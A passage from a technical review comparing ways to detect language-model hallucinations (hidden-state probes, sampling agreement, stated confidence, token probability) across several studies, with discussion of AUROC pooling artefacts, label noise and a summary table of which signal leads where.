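The order is much the same in both groups. Token probability moves from third place to first, but it leads the answer probe by only 0.005. Stated confidence ranks answers better in the reasoning models but is worse calibrated there, which fits Zeng and colleagues' results on obscure facts. The comparison is weak evidence about reasoning training because the reasoning group has only two models, Ministral 8B and 14B, and the study didn't test their instruction-tuned versions. The other group includes models of up to 123B parameters.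 The researchers see little difference between the groups and suggest that short factual questions need little reasoning.

The hidden score, a fixed formula applied to the hidden states, repeats the reversal from the Qwen2.5 study. It has the best ECE in both groups and the worst AUROC. The researchers converted the score to a probability with a logistic regression, which predicts close to the average accuracy every time when its input carries little information.

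The position where a probe reads the model matters. The probe at the end of the answer ranks above P(True) and token probability in instruction-tuned models, and the probe at the end of the question ranks below both. The probes also differ in design, since the first is a small neural network and the second is linear. But a question probe of any design gives every answer to a question the same score, so it cannot rank those answers against each other.

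That limit is easy to miss in an AUROC. In a simulation, the researchers gave each question a difficulty drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and an equal chance of a wrong answer. A score based only on difficulty reached an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01, but it would be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question.

### Pooling across benchmarks in compact models

Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, tested six detectors on four instruction-tuned models of 1.5B to 3B parameters. The models answered 50 questions each from TruthfulQA, Natural Questions and ARC, which gives 600 answers. Self-evaluation asks the model to rate each claim in its answer from 1 to 10, so it is a form of stated confidence. (Other passages of the paper describe it as using five samples, so it isn't certain what the score measured.) Self-consistency compares five samples. Their AUROCs were:

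| Answers compared | Self-evaluation | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 pooled | 0.688 | 0.638 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.710 | 0.677 |
| Natural Questions | 0.555 | 0.64 |
| ARC | 0.715 | 0.932 |
| Average over pairs of model and benchmark | 0.627 | 0.686 |

Self-evaluation has the highest AUROC on the pooled answers, while self-consistency has the highest average AUROC across benchmarks. The rankings differ because the benchmarks have very different error rates. The models got 93% of the TruthfulQA questions wrong, 74% of Natural Questions and 2.5% of ARC. Pairing each of the 339 wrong answers with each of the 261 right ones gives about 88,500 pairs, and in 87% of them the two answers come from different benchmarks. The pooled AUROC therefore mostly measures whether a score is higher on TruthfulQA than on ARC. Self-consistency's pooled AUROC is lower than its AUROC on any single benchmark,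 so its scores can't have been comparable across benchmarks.

Neither ranking is well supported. The ARC figures depend on five wrong answers, and the confidence interval for the difference in the averages runs from −0.123 to 0.014.

In this study, semantic entropy was slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, the opposite of the expected pattern. Cherif reversed the score, which brought its AUROC to 0.527, and suggests that small models settle on common misconceptions when they are wrong. Three-quarters of the right answers came from ARC, so a difference between benchmarks could also produce the effect. *Mind the Gap* found that semantic entropy worked well on a 3B model with clinical questions, so small size alone doesn't explain the failure.

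### Supplied answers in quantized models

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports the widest gap between a probe and sampling. It tested three instruction-tuned models of 7B to 8B parameters, quantized to 4 bits, on four sets of 400 items. Linear probes at the best layer had AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000, while no sampling method had an AUROC above 0.541.

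The gap reveals almost nothing about sampling, because the benchmarks supplied the answers, one true and one false for each prompt. The probe read the hidden state after the supplied answer, but the sampling methods drew new answers from the prompt alone. A score that depends only on the prompt is the same for the true and false answers, so its AUROC should be about 0.5 however well the model knows the subject. Aiersilan makes the same point and expects sampling to recover when the model's own answers are judged.

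The probe figures are also hard to apply to a model's own errors, since the models didn't write the answers. The perfect scores came from a synthetic set of 400 items built from only 78 facts, so the same facts almost certainly appear in both the training and test data. The study does show that 4-bit storage leaves a strong truth signal in the hidden states, but it has no full-precision models for comparison.

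### Domain shift, sample counts and labels

In these studies, the researchers trained and tested their probes on the same datasets. This favours the probes, which learn from labelled answers, while sampling agreement and stated confidence need none. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.25 lower on missing words and 0.19 lower on Python functions than when training included those tasks. Both losses are larger than the answer probe's lead of 0.14 over stated confidence in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, so a probe that leads on familiar questions can come last on unfamiliar ones.

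The number of samples changes how sampling agreement compares with the other two signals. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 90% of its samples, five samples will all agree 59% of the time, ten 35% and twenty 12%. With five samples, more of these errors get the lowest possible entropy and tie with right answers that the model gives every time. Cherif used five samples and Ghosh and colleagues ten, so their results for sampling aren't directly comparable. Extra samples do little to detect self-consistent errors, and the share of these errors can itself reverse the order of semantic entropy and the probe, as the calculation from Tan, Sun and colleagues' figures showed.

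Graders introduce another bias. Ghosh and colleagues checked 200 automatic grades by hand and found five mistakes. All five were right answers to mathematics problems that the grader had rejected because of their formatting. If a tenth of the answers labelled wrong were in fact ordinary right answers, a signal with a true AUROC of 0.85 would score

0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.815

A probe trained to predict errors could recover some of this loss by learning which formats the grader rejects, but sampling agreement couldn't. The flawed labels would then make the probe look better than it is.

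The task can matter as much as any of these choices. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors, covering all three signals, through one pipeline on 17 datasets that included summarization, code and tool calls as well as questions. They tested four Llama and Qwen models fully and ran selected experiments at 70B parameters. Detector performance varied with both the task and the model, especially for self-reported confidence. Access to a model's internals raised the best achievable score but did not guarantee a consistent gain.

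### Which signal leads where

The table lists the comparisons between at least two of the signals. The sign ">" means "did better than", and a blank cell means the study did not make that comparison. Most of the instruction-tuned models were also preference-tuned.

| Models | Task | AUROC | Resolution or Brier score | ECE | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B–8B | Ten mixed datasets | Probe > P(True) | | | Orgad and colleagues |
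| Base, any size | Any | | | | None of these studies has all three signals |
| Instruction-tuned, 0.5B–7B | Recall and mathematics | | Sampling > probe > stated | Stated > probe > sampling | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Instruction-tuned, 1.5B–3B | Three question sets | Sampling and self-evaluation change places | | Sampling > self-evaluation, by 0.02 | Cherif |
| Instruction-tuned, 4B | Trivia | Probe > stated | | | Cacioli |
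| Instruction-tuned, 7B–14B | Trivia and science | Probe > sampling, with rare exceptions | | | Tan, Sun and colleagues |
| Instruction-tuned, 7B–123B | Short factual questions | Probe > stated | Probe > stated | Probe > stated | *Calibration Is Not Enough* |
| 1B–14B | Tool calls | Internal signals > sampling | | | *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* |
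| Qwen3 with reasoning off, 0.6B–32B | MMLU-Pro | Sampling > stated | | | Tao and colleagues |
| Reasoning, 8B and 14B | Short factual questions | Probe > stated | Probe > stated | Probe > stated | *Calibration Is Not Enough* |
| Reasoning, 4B–20B | Reasoning and science | Sampling > stated, by less at each size | | | Pandey and colleagues |
| Reasoning, 120B | Reasoning and science | Stated > sampling | | | Pandey and colleagues |
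| Supervised against preference-tuned, same model | Any | | | | None |

In the table, every probe trained on right and wrong answers has a higher AUROC than the sampling agreement or stated confidence it was compared with, apart from the exceptions in Tan, Sun and colleagues' data. Token probability comes closer to the probes, and did slightly better than the answer probe in the reasoning models of *Calibration Is Not Enough*. Sampling agreement clearly beats a probe in only one row, where the probe forecast disagreement. The ranking of sampling agreement and stated confidence is less consistent. In Pandey and colleagues' reasoning models, semantic entropy does better at 4B and stated confidence does better at 120B. In Tao and colleagues' models without reasoning, sampling still does better at 32B.

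Most of the blanks are in the columns for resolution and ECE, and in the rows for base models and single stages of tuning. Zhang and colleagues compared 30 base and tuned models but used no probes, so their study doesn't fill these blanks. No row has all three signals for a reasoning model, and no study in the table measured a probe's AUROC alongside both other signals on the same answers. Outside the table, Li, Fang and colleagues did so in their benchmark, and the results depended on the task and the model.
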